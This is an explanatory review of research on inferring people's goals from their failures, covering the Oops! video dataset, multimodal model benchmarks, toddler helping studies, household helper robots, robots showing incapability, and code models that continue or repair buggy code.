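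Idrees and Choi come closest to having a robot infer the goal from a person's failure. Their program takes one video of someone failing at a physical feat, such as a backflip, and converts the person's movement into one that a simulated humanoid can follow. GPT-5 infers from frames of the video what the person was trying to do, writes three candidate reward functions and estimates when the movement stops being useful. The humanoid learns to copy the person up to about that point and then to finish the task for the reward.

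The humanoid trained with both the inferred goal and the person's movement succeeded on 100% of attempts at kicking a football into a goal and walking along a log, 99.3% at kicking a target, 75.8% at jumping onto a box, 56.3% at a handstand and 41.7% at a backflip. Humanoids trained with the inferred goal but without the person's movement succeeded at none of the six tasks, so the goal alone was not enough for them to learn how to do the tasks.

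Useful movement could also continue after the failure became visible. In the handstand video, GPT-5 placed the start of the failure at 2.5 to 2.8 seconds, but the humanoid did best when it followed the person until about 6.7 seconds. By then, the humanoid was already upside down with its hands on the ground and only had to hold the position.

Idrees and Choi wrote the tests of success by hand so that GPT-5 would not evaluate its own output. They also used the humanoid's success rate on these tests to choose among the three reward functions. GPT-5 therefore generated the proposals about what each person had been trying to do, but Idrees and Choi selected among them using a human definition of the task.

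## Learning goals from videos of accidents

Idrees and Choi's program starts from one video of a failure and infers the goal using a model that already contains a lot of knowledge about people. Another approach is to train a network on thousands of videos of people failing and see whether it learns about goals. Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019), in *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, made a dataset from "fail" videos on the internet. They argue that most video collections show competent people, which makes it hard for a network to learn the difference between what someone does and what they meant to do.

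### Collecting and labelling the accidents

The Oops! dataset has 20,338 clips totaling over 50 hours. The researchers downloaded compilations from YouTube and split them into scenes with software. They discarded scenes shorter than 3 seconds, which were probably incomplete, and scenes longer than 30 seconds, which probably contained several unrelated events. The median clip lasts 7.6 seconds. In one clip, a person tries to jump off a raft and trips into the sea. Some people slip, while others plan badly or don't know something important, such as that fire is hot.

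Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, marked the moment when each action started to become unintentional. Three workers marked each clip, and their answers typically differed by about half a second. The researchers removed clips if most workers saw no failure or if the failure came at the very beginning or end. This left 7,368 labelled clips for training and 6,739 for testing.

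They set three tasks:

- Classify a one-second piece of video as coming before the failure, containing its start or coming after it.
- Locate the moment when the failure starts.
- Anticipate the failure 1.5 seconds before it starts.

None of these tasks asks what the person wanted. The table shows how often different methods located the failure correctly.

| Method | Within 1 second (%) | Within 0.25 seconds (%) |
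|---|---|---|
| Another human worker | 88.0 | 62.1 |
| Network trained on Kinetics, then on Oops! | 75.9 | 46.7 |
| Network trained to judge playback speed | 65.3 | 36.6 |
| Always guessing the middle of the clip | 53.1 | 21.0 |
| Amount of motion only | 50.7 | 23.1 |
| Chance | 25.9 | 6.8 |

Kinetics is a collection of more than 600,000 videos labelled with the actions they show, and most of those actions succeed. Training the playback-speed network required far fewer labels. The researchers sped up or slowed down unlabelled videos and trained the network to detect the change, because speed affects whether an action looks deliberate. For example, someone who sits down slowly seems to do it on purpose, while someone who drops suddenly into a seat seems to have fallen.

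The Kinetics network also did best on the other two tasks. It classified 64.0% of pieces correctly, where guessing would give 33.3%, and scored 59.7% at anticipating failures, where guessing would give 50%.

### How a fall gives the failure away

A network can locate a failure without any information about the goal. People who fall tend to move suddenly, and measuring the amount of motion located the failure to within a second about half the time. Always guessing the middle of the clip worked slightly better, presumably because editors of these compilations tend to include a short lead-up and a short aftermath. Cuts in the film can also be a clue. When Chinchure, Ravi and colleagues (2024) later reused the test clips for *Black Swan*, they had to remove some that still contained more than one scene.

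Epstein and colleagues point out that their networks did better than the motion measurement and so weren't relying on motion alone. But a network that had learned to recognise falling bodies would also do better. Someone diving off a pier and someone falling off it can look much alike, so to tell them apart an observer has to consider what each person wanted. Oops! doesn't test this directly, because every clip contains a failure and the network only has to identify when it happens.

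There is some evidence that the networks were not just detecting falls. In a set of 270 clips sorted by cause, accidents due to the surroundings, such as slipping on ice, were among the hardest for them. However, this may be because it is difficult to see exactly when a slip begins.

### A video as a path

Epstein and Vondrick (2020), in *Learning Goals from Failure*, tested whether a network trained to spot failures also learns about goals. They cite research on toddlers who complete failed acts as an inspiration. Unlike inverse planning, their method doesn't need a list of possible goals or a model of how people plan. It works as follows:

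1. The program divides a video into one-second clips. A network that detects short movements converts each clip into 512 numbers, called features.
2. A second network, a Transformer, adjusts each clip's features to take account of the other clips. The adjusted features are points in a 512-dimensional space, and together they form a path that represents the video.
3. From each point, the program predicts whether the failure is still to come, is starting or has already started.
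4. From the whole path, the program predicts whether the clips are in the right order and come from the same video. To train it, the researchers sometimes swap two parts of a video or insert part of another one.

Training minimises the errors in the last two steps, counting errors about the failure twice as much as errors about the order. It uses no labels for what anyone wanted.

To see whether the path contained information about goals anyway, Epstein and Vondrick asked workers "What was the goal in this video?" and "What went wrong?" They reduced the answers to a subject, a verb and an object, such as "athlete wins game". They then froze the network and trained a simple decoder to predict these words from its features. The decoder had to predict the goal for clips before the failure and what went wrong for clips after it.

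The decoder therefore learns to predict goals from the part of the video before anything goes wrong. In Meltzoff's experiment, by contrast, the failed attempts were the toddlers' only evidence of the goal. Epstein and Vondrick had to change the features of the failed part of a video before they could get a goal from it.

### Correcting the path

They call this process "auto-correct", after the feature in word processors. The program takes the features of the clips that it classifies as failed and calculates which small changes would make them look more intentional. It changes each number by 0.03 in the right direction and repeats this up to 25 times, stopping early if it no longer classifies any clip as failed. It tries to minimise this score:

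J = max(0, L_order(new) − L_order(old)) + 2 × Σ L_fail(new)

L_fail is large when a clip doesn't look intentional, and Σ adds it up over the clips. L_order is large when the clips don't seem to belong together in that order. The first term penalises changes that make the path less coherent, so that the new ending still fits the beginning.

Researchers use the same technique to create adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network misclassify them. These changes often mean nothing to a person, so the corrected path may not show the intended goal even if the network classifies it as intentional.

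To check this, Epstein and Vondrick searched for real clips with features close to the corrected ones, and they show examples in which the clips found were of people succeeding. They also ran the decoder on failed clips before and after correction. Correction made the true goal appear among the decoder's top five answers 1.6 percentage points more often, and the description of the failure 3.3 points less often. Extending the path in a straight line from the part before the failure changed these figures by 0.6 and 0.5 points. Correction therefore seems to move the features toward the goal, but only slightly.

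A correction produces a new set of numbers, not a video of the person succeeding or a movement that would have worked. Any words come from the decoder, which learned them from human descriptions, and any pictures come from existing videos.

The correction may not represent success. The network's examples of intentional action come from the parts of Oops! clips before the accident, which mostly show people still trying. For a failed jump, the nearest point that looks intentional could represent the run-up rather than a completed jump.

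### Whether the network needed to see failures

Epstein and Vondrick conclude that seeing failures is crucial for learning about goals. The table compares their network with others, including one trained on Kinetics. The word scores are averages for subjects, verbs and objects, and cover descriptions of both goals and failures.

| Features | Pieces classified correctly (%) | Word correct on first guess (%) | Word in top five (%) | All three words correct on first guess (%) | All three words in top five (%) |
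|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network, trained on Oops! | 77.9 | 36.3 | 62.3 | 3.3 | 14.4 |
| Movement network only, trained on Oops! | 59.4 | 33.5 | 60.3 | 2.9 | 13.9 |
| Movement network, trained on Kinetics | 53.6 | 30.0 | 63.2 | 2.1 | 16.5 |
| Random features | not reported | 30.4 | 51.3 | 1.4 | 8.7 |

The full network classified pieces of video much more accurately than even the Kinetics network with further training on Oops!, which scored 64.0%. The movement network had also trained on failures but scored only 59.4%, so most of the full network's advantage seems to come from comparing different moments in a video.

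For goals, the full network did better than the Kinetics network on the first guess but worse when the top five guesses counted. Random features did about as well as Kinetics on the first guess for single words, probably because the decoder can score well by giving common words such as "man". The networks trained on Oops! also had an advantage because the test used the same kind of footage.

Auto-correct worked better with the full network than with the Kinetics network, where it raised the goal's top-five score by only 0.4 points. But it raised the score by just 0.3 points with the movement network trained on failures, so training on failures doesn't by itself explain why the full network did better.

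A fairer test would train the full network on a similar number of successful videos. Without that comparison, it's unclear whether a network has to see failures to learn about goals, but the results do show that failure videos with one inexpensive label each can be about as useful as a much larger set of labelled successes.

### Training on goals directly

In *Tragedy Plus Time*, Chakravarthy, Fang and Yang (2022) trained their network on videos labelled with goals. They sorted 2,100 Oops! videos into 44 kinds of goal and 30 kinds of mishap. In one video, a man swings at a ball and lands on his face. Standard action-recognition programs label it "faceplant", although he wanted to hit the ball.

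The network scored a mean average precision of 52.6% for goals and 41.1% for mishaps, compared with about 3% by chance. However, many of the goals come close to describing what the person is visibly doing before the accident, such as riding a bike. The researchers also let annotators discard videos with ambiguous goals, where an observer would have the most to infer.

### Multimodal models

Multimodal models, which take in video as well as text, can answer questions about a failure. Grover, Vineet and Rawat (2024), in *Navigating Hallucinations for Reasoning of Unintentional Activities*, asked several early models why the actions in Oops! clips had failed. The best, Video ChatGPT, scored 0.242 out of 1 when asked directly and 0.279 when it first had to describe the video and infer the goal. In a multiple-choice version, giving it the goal raised its score from 0.457 to 0.667. The goal may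 help a model explain the failure, but a description of the goal also reveals part of what is in the video.

Chinchure and colleagues built a harder test, BlackSwanSuite, from 1,655 Oops! clips. They split each clip into the lead-up, the accident and the aftermath. In some questions they hid the accident and asked what had happened, and in others they showed the whole clip. Many of the wrong answer options were guesses that people had made before seeing the rest of the video.

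| Question | People (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident hidden, choose an explanation | 90.0 | 65.1 | 58.7 |
| Accident hidden, accept or reject an explanation | 85.3 | 62.4 | 63.2 |
| Whole clip, choose a description | 95.3 | 79.3 | 71.0 |
| Whole clip, accept or reject an explanation | 92.0 | 60.1 | 52.9 |

Part of the difficulty was recognizing what the videos showed. On a sample of questions with the accident hidden, the accuracy of LLaVA-Video, an open model, rose from 58.6% to 65.0% when people described the lead-up and aftermath for it, and to 68.6% when they also explained how the two differed.

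GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are now old, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better. CogVL's *The 1st BlackSwan Challenge* has turned the test into a competition. *SPIKE-RL* (Ravi, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025) tested newer but much smaller open models on choosing a description of the whole clip. A version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 67.2%, and 69.5% when the paper's program selected more frames from surprising moments. A larger version scored 71.7% with the same program.

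To find surprising moments, the program has the model write several predictions of what will happen next. It calculates the probability of each prediction before and after the model receives the next frame, and counts a large change as a surprise. On Oops!, the biggest surprise was within a quarter of a second of the failure 62.9% of the time, slightly more often than the human worker's answer. But it was within one second only 69.1% of the time, compared with 88.0% for the worker and 75.9% for the Kinetics network in 2019, because the program often chose a different moment entirely. The program never has to name a goal, so even human-level accuracy at locating failures wouldn't show that a model understands what people want.

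*EgoIntent* (2026) tests intentions more directly, though in everyday activities rather than failures. It uses 3,014 short clips from first-person videos and stops each one before the outcome, so neither an accident nor a finished result reveals the answer. The questions cover what the person is trying to do now, how that fits into the larger task and what they will do next. People scored 70.7%, 16.9 points more than the best of 15 models. Three of the four models tested with only the last frame did better than with the whole clip in order, which suggests that they relied more on the scene than on the person's movements.

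The setting of a video can also mislead a model. *Learning to Deny* (2026) tested 20 multimodal models on videos where the setting suggests an action that doesn't happen, and most detected its absence less than half the time. A model that relies on the setting could name a plausible goal for many Oops! clips without using the failed attempt at all. For example, it could guess that a skateboarder near a ramp is trying to jump.

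The problem may not be specific to intentions. *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) found that models that did well on one kind of video question tended to do well on the others. Three models showed no clear difference in performance between questions about intentions and paired questions about physical movement in the same videos. With only 50 pairs, the comparison could have missed a modest difference.

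## Toddlers and robots that help people who fail

Someone who sees an accident in person, rather than on video, can help the person as well as name their goal, and toddlers often do help. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) gave 24 children aged 18 months ten chances to help a man they had just met.

### Ten problems for an adult

According to the Max Planck Society's *Baby's helping hands* (2006), Warneken played the man himself. In one task, he was hanging clothes on a line when he dropped a peg and couldn't reach it. Each task had a control version in which much the same thing happened but caused him no trouble. For example, he threw the peg down on purpose. The table gives one example of each kind of problem.

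| Kind of problem | What went wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Object out of reach | He drops a marker and reaches for it in vain | He throws the marker on the floor |
| Obstacle | With his hands full of magazines, he bumps into the closed doors of the cabinet he wants to put them in | He bumps into the doors while lifting the magazines onto the top of the cabinet |
| Wrong result | A book slips off the stack he is building | He puts the book down beside the stack |
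| Wrong means | A spoon falls through a hole in a box, and he tries to get it back through the hole, unaware of a flap in the side | He throws the spoon into the box |

For the first 10 seconds, Warneken looked only at the object. For the next 10 he also looked at the child, and after that he named the object ("My marker!"). He never asked for help, and he didn't thank or reward the children who gave it. Each child saw five tasks with the problem and the other five in the control version, so every comparison was between two groups of 12 children.

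In six of the ten tasks, children took the helpful action significantly more often when Warneken had a problem. They handed him a peg, a marker and a paper ball, put the fallen book on the stack, opened the cabinet and got the spoon out through the flap. The difference was not significant in the other four tasks. Twenty-two of the 24 children helped at least once, after an average of 5.2 seconds, and 84% of the helping acts came in the first 10 seconds, before he had looked at the child.

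The cabinet task has a better control than the peg task. A man who throws a peg away doesn't need it, but he also shows no interest in it, so a child might be responding only to whether he seems interested in the peg. The cabinet results are harder to explain this way, because the man bumps into the same doors with the same magazines in both versions and only his apparent goal differs.

Warneken and Tomasello gave similar tasks to three human-raised chimpanzees aged three to four and a half, with a familiar caretaker in Warneken's role. Across the five reaching tasks, each chimpanzee could fetch an object up to 13 times when the caretaker was reaching for it and up to 13 times in the control. The three chimpanzees did so 5, 10 and 9 times when she was reaching, and 0, 3 and 0 times in the control. They took 12.9 seconds on average, longer than the children. They did not reliably help with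 the other kinds of problem, even in two extra tasks that made the problem more obvious.

Chimpanzees in some cases respond differently to people who are unable to do something and people who are unwilling, so a failure to recognise inability may not be the whole reason. Warneken and Tomasello point out that an outstretched arm shows both what the person wants and how to help. These chimpanzees had also received rewards for handing over things they were already holding, though not for fetching them.

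*Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, a 2007 follow-up, used 36 chimpanzees born in the wild and 36 toddlers. The experimenter varied whether the person reached for an object and whether he offered a reward for it. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Study videos* page, both species helped whether or not they could expect a reward, and kept helping when it took more effort. In another experiment, a chimpanzee released a chain so that another could open a door, so chimpanzees can deal with some obstacles, at least for each other.

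### Finding an act that works

A toddler who works out that an adult wants a dumbbell in two pieces knows what to do with it, but helping often requires more than knowing the goal. Warneken and Tomasello argue that a helper must know both what the other person wants and what is preventing them from getting it. *A construct divided*, a 2014 review of how children help, share and comfort, adds that the helper must recognise an action that would solve the problem.

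When Warneken was trying to put magazines in a cabinet, the children opened the doors, which he had not tried to do. If they had only been finishing what he started, they would have picked up the magazines and tried to put them inside. To get the spoon, they used a flap that he seemed not to know about. The book task is the exception, because putting the book on the stack both helps him and finishes his act.

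Infants sometimes find a way to help even when they can't copy it from anything a person did. Kenward and Gredebäck (2013), in *Infants Help a Non-Human Agent*, showed sixty 17-month-olds a yellow ball with fabric eyes, which an experimenter moved with a hidden magnet. The ball travelled toward a larger pink ball, met a barrier of three blocks, went up and down beside it and then knocked into the middle block. In the control, the ball made exactly the same movements, but only the middle block was there, so the ball could have gone around it.

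Forty percent of the infants moved the ball past the complete barrier at least once, compared with 23% in the control. On average, they did this on 15% of trials, versus 5% in the control, a difference that only just reached significance (p = .039). Few infants were imitating the ball, since both groups copied its knocking on about 6% of trials, and those who lifted it over the wall did something it had never done. The infants were much less helpful to the ball than 18-month-olds are to adults, though, and most never helped it.

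Choosing the most useful way to help seems to be harder than finding some way to help. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2025) define helping as an action that aims to raise another person's utility, the rewards of what that person is doing minus its costs. They let three-year-olds clear one of two obstacles, one blocking a short path and the other a long one, for a character who was collecting objects. Against the researchers' prediction, the children did not favour the short path. They did better when they judged two other characters, correctly picking out the one who had made the journey easier as the one who had helped.

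Twelve-month-olds showed no sign of even the simpler judgement. They expected a character to take an efficient route to its goal, but they did not expect a helper to move an obstacle that was in the way rather than one that wasn't. The Bayes factor was 0.11, meaning the results were about nine times as likely if infants had no such expectation as if they had one.

### For the person, the company or the task

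A child who opens a cabinet for the man with the magazines may care about him, or may just enjoy joining in with an adult. The child could also have taken on the man's goal, and now want the magazines in the cabinet too. This last possibility, called goal contagion, would make helping an extension of what toddlers do in Meltzoff's test.

Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012), in *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*, studied why children help by measuring their pupils, which widen with arousal. Thirty-six two-year-olds watched a man drop either the last can for a tower or the crayon he was drawing with. One group could then help him. Parents held back the children in the other two groups, and another adult helped the man in one group while nobody helped him in the other. Afterwards, the children's pupils were 11% wider than before if nobody had helped, and 4% wider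 in both of the other groups. The children seem to have been as satisfied by someone else's help as by their own, which suggests they didn't want to help for the credit.

The man never finished his tower or drawing, even after he got the object back. This counts somewhat against the idea that children only wanted to see the task completed, although they may have been satisfied once he had the object. Hepach and colleagues cite separate evidence that toddlers help more when they feel concern for the person. If toddlers only wanted to see the tower finished, they should help equally no matter who was building it.

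Pletti, Scheel and Paulus (2017), in *Intrinsic Altruism or Social Motivation*, reply that pupils also widen with attention, surprise and the effort of remembering something. So a child held back from a game, or one still thinking about a can on the floor, might show the same widening as a sympathetic child.

Pletti and colleagues make a similar objection to *Young Children Want to See Others Get the Help They Need* (2016). In its first experiment, 51 two-year-olds tended to fetch the object an adult needed, even though picking up other objects would have tidied the room just as well, and children with wider pupils acted sooner. But Pletti and colleagues note that wider pupils predicted speed whether or not the first object a child picked up was useful. The children also kept collecting objects after handing over all the useful ones, as if it were a game. The second experiment is harder to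 explain as a wish to play, because 64 children showed more arousal when one adult responded inappropriately to another adult's need, but not in a version without a social element.

Tidying up looks like the weakest of these explanations. The pupil studies don't show whether toddlers care about the person or about having company, and a child could easily care about both.

By the age of three, children sometimes give an adult what she needs instead of what she asks for. In *Chimpanzees help others with what they want* (Hepach, Benziad and Tomasello, 2019), an adult needed a long stick to get a marble out of a box but mistakenly reached for a short one that wouldn't work. When the child and the adult could both see the sticks properly, children gave her the long one on 78% of trials, compared with 38% when she had no marble to get.

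This difference disappeared (33% and 35%) when covers hid the sticks' lengths from the adult but not from the child. This is odd, because the covers gave the adult a good excuse for choosing badly. The children may have been less confident about overruling someone whose view of the sticks differed from their own. Overruling a request also risks giving help that the person doesn't want.

Eight chimpanzees did a similar task with another chimpanzee. They gave their partner the long tool more often when the partner was reaching for it and had a use for it (66%) than when there was no use for it (47%), but they did not correct a mistaken reach (49% and 53%).

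### A robot that has to know when to do nothing

Robot researchers began by inferring goals from people who succeed. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) describes Watch-And-Help, a 2021 benchmark in which a program watches a demonstration of a household task, infers the goal and then helps a simulated person achieve it in a different home. *NOPA* (2023) introduced an online version, in which the helper must infer the goal while the person is still working. The helper may not know which objects the person needs, how many, or where they should go. *MindZero* (2026), which uses the same test, adds that the helper can't see the whole home at once.

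*MindPower* (2025) focuses on people who need help. In each of its 590 examples, a person either has a false belief, such as thinking an object is somewhere it isn't, or has a goal they haven't stated. The program watches a complete video before proposing what to do, and nobody carries out the proposal.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *MindHelper*, put the same two situations into a running simulation. The robot works in a closed loop, which means that its actions change what it sees next:

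1. The robot receives a view of the home and of what the person is doing.
2. It judges whether the person has a false belief or an unstated goal, and whether this is holding them up. Repeatedly failing at a step is one sign of an unstated goal, and searching for something is another.
3. If the person needs help, the robot takes the smallest action that would provide it, such as fetching an object or completing the step. Otherwise it does nothing.
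4. The simulation carries out the action, the person continues, and the robot receives a new view.

In one episode, a man called David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot does nothing as long as his mistake doesn't affect him. When he looks for the apple and can't find it, the robot takes it out of the refrigerator and gives it to him.

Zhang and colleagues tested nine existing models and their own system, MindClaw. The second column of the table shows how often each one acted within the right period when someone needed help, and the third shows how often it did not intervene at any point when nobody needed help. The researchers watched recordings to judge whether the robot had completed the task.

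| System | Helped at the right time (%) | Did nothing when not needed (%) | Completed the task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindClaw | 35.71 | 99.90 | 14.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.59 | 99.51 | 3.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.00 | 86.61 | 2.25 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.05 | 94.27 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.00 | 99.96 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 2.30 | 99.89 | 0.00 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.14 | 99.87 | 0.00 |
| Video-R1 | 12.00 | 99.31 | 0.00 |
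| OneThinker | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| VideoAuto-R1 | 7.14 | 94.80 | 0.00 |

The high scores in the third column mean little by themselves. OneThinker got its perfect score by never acting, and Qwen3-VL-8B did nothing in 98.86% of episodes. Zhang and colleagues average the two timing scores, so a robot that never acts would get 50%, compared with 55.05% for GPT-5.4 and 67.81% for MindClaw.

MindClaw keeps a table of where each object is and, separately, where each person thinks it is. At every step, a component called the Trigger decides whether to update the table, reason about the person, act or do nothing. The Trigger follows rules that another model wrote by comparing earlier successes and failures. MindClaw completed 3.06% of tasks without those rules and none without the table.

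These results are weaker evidence about failed attempts than the design might suggest. The scores combine false beliefs with unstated goals, and the table of object locations obviously helps with false beliefs. The table cannot record that someone has tried a cupboard door three times, so MindClaw's lead may come mostly from cases where people look for things in the wrong place. Timing was also only part of the difficulty, since MindClaw predicted just 5.88% of the individual actions in the correct solutions.

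### How much initiative people want

The people in MindHelper are simulated, so they can't find a robot annoying. *GOMA* (2024) had 12 people do simulated chores with an assistant that could offer information and ask questions. They rated how helpful it was, how well it understood their goal, and whether it communicated more than necessary, so a talkative assistant could score lower even if it was useful. *NOPA* also included real people, who controlled the main character in ten episodes while the researchers measured how much a helper sped them up, though speed alone wouldn't show whether they liked having the helper.

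*Smart Help* (2024) describes a program that decides when to step in by inferring what a person can do as well as what they want, and looking for the bottleneck in their task. It is designed particularly with vulnerable people in mind. A person who is slow but capable may need no help, while one who can't reach a shelf may need it straight away. *HelpMeOut* (2026), a benchmark that draws on neuropsychology, tests whether systems can monitor household tasks for errors.

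People in the *GOMA* and *NOPA* experiments did ordinary chores such as setting a table. Neither experiment measured after how many failed attempts people would want a robot to step in. Most of the toddlers who helped Warneken did so within 10 seconds, but he had staged the problem and was not going to solve it himself.

### When the robot is the one that fails

A robot that can't finish a task may need help from a person, who has to work out what it was trying to do. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, tested whether people can tell this when the robot simply fails several times, and whether a movement designed to look like an attempt works better.

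If a cup is too heavy, the robot's hand gets as far as the cup and stops. Kwon and colleagues had the rest of the body imitate what the hand would have done. The hand stays on the cup while the elbow rises. To find such a movement, a program minimises this cost, along with a penalty for jerky motion:

cost = −Σ |v_b| × |v*| × (cos θ_b)^k

Here v* is the movement the hand would have made, v_b is the movement of another part of the body (the elbow, shoulder or base), and θ_b is the angle between them. The number k sets how much direction matters compared with size. Suppose the hand would have moved straight up, and the elbow could either rise 10 centimetres or move 15 centimetres at 45 degrees to the vertical. Since |v*| is the same for both movements, we can leave it out of the scores. When k is 1, the movements score 10 and 10.6, so the program would choose the slanted one. When k is 3, the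 value used in the study, they score 10 and 5.3, so it chooses the vertical one.

Two preliminary studies, with 60 people each, determined how the robot would move. People found the robot's goal easier to recognise if it made the attempt quickly and returned at a moderate speed, and if it did this three times instead of once.

In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting a cup, opening a locked cabinet or pushing a shelf that wouldn't move. Half saw the designed attempts. The others saw the robot reach the point of failure, back away and return, with the same timing and number of repetitions. Of those who saw the designed attempts, 95% ranked the correct goal first out of four, compared with 60% of those who saw the repeated failures and 25% expected from guessing.

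The improvement was largest for pushing. Touching a shelf and withdrawing could be an attempt to push it, knock on it or feel it, and two more touches don't show which. Reaching for a cup already suggests lifting it, so the designed movement added less there. Meltzoff's adult was more informative than the robot that only repeated its failure, because he varied his failed attempts.

The designed attempts also made it clearer why the robot had failed. On average, people ranked the true cause 1.98 out of five after designed attempts, compared with 3.02 after repeated failures. When they later compared the two robots, they were more willing to help the one that made designed attempts.

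Kwon and colleagues' method works only when the robot's hand can't move any further toward its goal. A robot that can't see the cup, or can't get a grip on it, would have to show its problem another way.

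## Buggy code as evidence of what a programmer wants

A programmer whose code fails has already left a written record of the attempt, whereas a stuck robot has to show people what it was trying to do. Names and comments describe the intended result, the structure shows how the programmer planned to reach it, and tests give examples of correct output. An error message shows where the plan failed. A reader can use these together to infer the intended result, even though the code never produces it.

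### One line in two functions

This Python function is almost certainly wrong:

```
def average(values):
    total = sum(values)
    return total / (len(values) - 1)
```

For the numbers 2, 4 and 6 it returns 6, although their average is 4. For a single number it stops with a division-by-zero error. But the same last line is probably right here:

```
def variance(values):
    mean = sum(values) / len(values)
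    total = sum((v - mean) ** 2 for v in values)
    return total / (len(values) - 1)
```

Statisticians divide by n − 1 when they use a sample to estimate how spread out a whole population is, because dividing by n gives an estimate that is slightly too low on average. Whether dividing by n − 1 looks like a mistake therefore depends on the function's name. But if a function called "average" added up squared deviations before dividing by n − 1, the programmer probably wanted a variance and chose the wrong name.

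Suppose the programmer asks an assistant to add a weighted average below the faulty function. The assistant can treat the existing code in three ways:

- It can continue the code as written, and subtract 1 in the new function too. This is what an observer who rules out error would do.
- It can discard the body and write a new one from the name. That fixes the average, but it would also lose anything useful in the old body, such as a line that skips missing values.
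- It can repair the code by removing the "− 1", keep the rest, and then write the weighted average. This is the goal reading.

### PROUST and the rainfall problem

PROUST, an early program, looked for bugs in beginners' Pascal programs by inferring what the programmer intended. Johnson and Soloway (1983) describe a student who had to average a series of numbers, stopping at 99999. The student's program read the first number, then kept adding 1 to it instead of reading the next one, so it averaged every whole number from that number up to 99998.

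The student had also written "Count := Count+1" to get the next value of a counter. Johnson and Soloway suggest that the student overgeneralised from this and thought adding 1 to any variable would fetch its next value. PROUST reported to the student that line 11 seemed to be an attempt to read the next input, which needed a READ statement.

Running the program would not have revealed this. Many different bugs can send a program into an endless loop, for example, so the loop alone doesn't identify the bug. In *Intention-Based Diagnosis of Programming Errors* (1984), Johnson and Soloway argue that reasoning backwards from faulty behaviour fails because beginners write such varied programs. PROUST instead reconstructed how the student could have arrived at the code:

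1. It started from a description of the assignment and split it into goals, such as counting the valid inputs.
2. For each goal, it looked up plans that programmers use, including bad plans common among beginners.
3. It matched each plan against the student's code.
4. If the match was imperfect, it looked for a rule that explained the difference, either as an unusual but correct variation or as a known kind of bug.
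5. It compared the possible explanations and preferred the one with fewer or less serious bugs.

The last step matters when one piece of code fits two intentions. In one assignment, students had to record daily rainfall and report the number of valid days, the number of rainy days and the average. One program increased a variable called "Valid" only on dry days and divided the total rainfall by it. The student may have meant to increase "Valid" on rainy days too and left out a line. Or the student may have meant to count dry and rainy days separately, forgotten to add them together and used one variable for two purposes. PROUST chose the missing line because its error model, which ranked bugs by severity, treated using one variable for two purposes as a very serious bug.

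Johnson and Soloway tested PROUST on 206 students' first syntactically correct attempts at the rainfall problem. It gave full reports on 137 of them (67%). Those programs contained 444 bugs, of which PROUST correctly identified 419 (94%), but it also reported 32 bugs that didn't exist. PROUST was designed to withhold findings when its interpretation was uncertain, so the 94% excludes the programs that were hardest for it to interpret. It also had a description of the assignment and a library of plans tailored to that assignment. Johnson and Soloway's journal article *PROUST* (1985) describes the same approach.

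### Models that continue the mistake

People had to write PROUST's plans by hand. Language models learn from existing code, and early ones tended to continue a programmer's mistakes. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex, reports that Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt also told it to write correct code. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that larger versions wrote more correct code overall, but the gap in correctness between buggy and clean prompts widened.

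*Inverse Scaling* attributes the model's bugs to its training data, where buggy code is more likely than clean code to be followed by more buggy code. A model trained to predict the next piece of text therefore predicts well by adding bugs. Its output may even reflect a sound inference about how careful the programmer is. But the programmer wants help reaching a goal rather than a prediction of what they would have typed.

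Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) directly compared continuing buggy code, discarding it and repairing it in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*. They gave models a description of a task and the first part of a program. In one set of 1,896 examples, they had introduced a bug by reversing an operator, such as changing a plus to a minus. The other set used real programming contest submissions that the same person had later corrected. The table shows how often CodeGen-2B, a small model of the time, produced a program that passed all the tests.

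| What happened to the partial code | Reversed operators (%) | Real submissions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code, continued | 54.9 | 37.8 |
| Buggy code, continued | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Buggy code, discarded | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| Buggy code, repaired and then continued | 24.9 | 7.2 |
| Buggy code, continued and then repaired | 23.6 | 4.7 |

Continuing the buggy code worked worse than starting with no code. When the bugs were reversed operators, repairing the code worked best, but with real submissions, discarding the code worked slightly better than repairing it. Treating buggy code as evidence of the programmer's goal only helps if the repairer can find the error. One repair method looked for the line to which a model assigned the lowest probability, which works better for a reversed operator than for a plausible but mistaken approach. The other used a repair tool designed for small slips such as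 wrong operators.

Unfinished code is also hard to judge because it may not be wrong yet. Dinh and colleagues call errors in it "potential bugs" because the code that follows can often still make the program work.

Some later models still repeated errors. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 completed a piece of code with the same bug that the code's developers had made and later fixed.

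### Agents that build on their own errors

Coding agents now write whole features, run the results and revise them. *FeatureArc* (2026) tests how well they extend a program in stages, with mistakes from one stage carrying over to the next. After a failed stage, the agents did not notice the earlier errors in 94.9% of the following stages. They also did not check their work much more after a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 spent about 15% of its actions on testing after both failed and successful stages.

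The agents usually stopped once their own tests passed, but passing those tests was a poor predictor of success on the hidden tests. In comparisons of runs on the same task and stage, the average pass rate on hidden tests was 52.9% if the agent's final tests had passed and 47.9% if they had failed.

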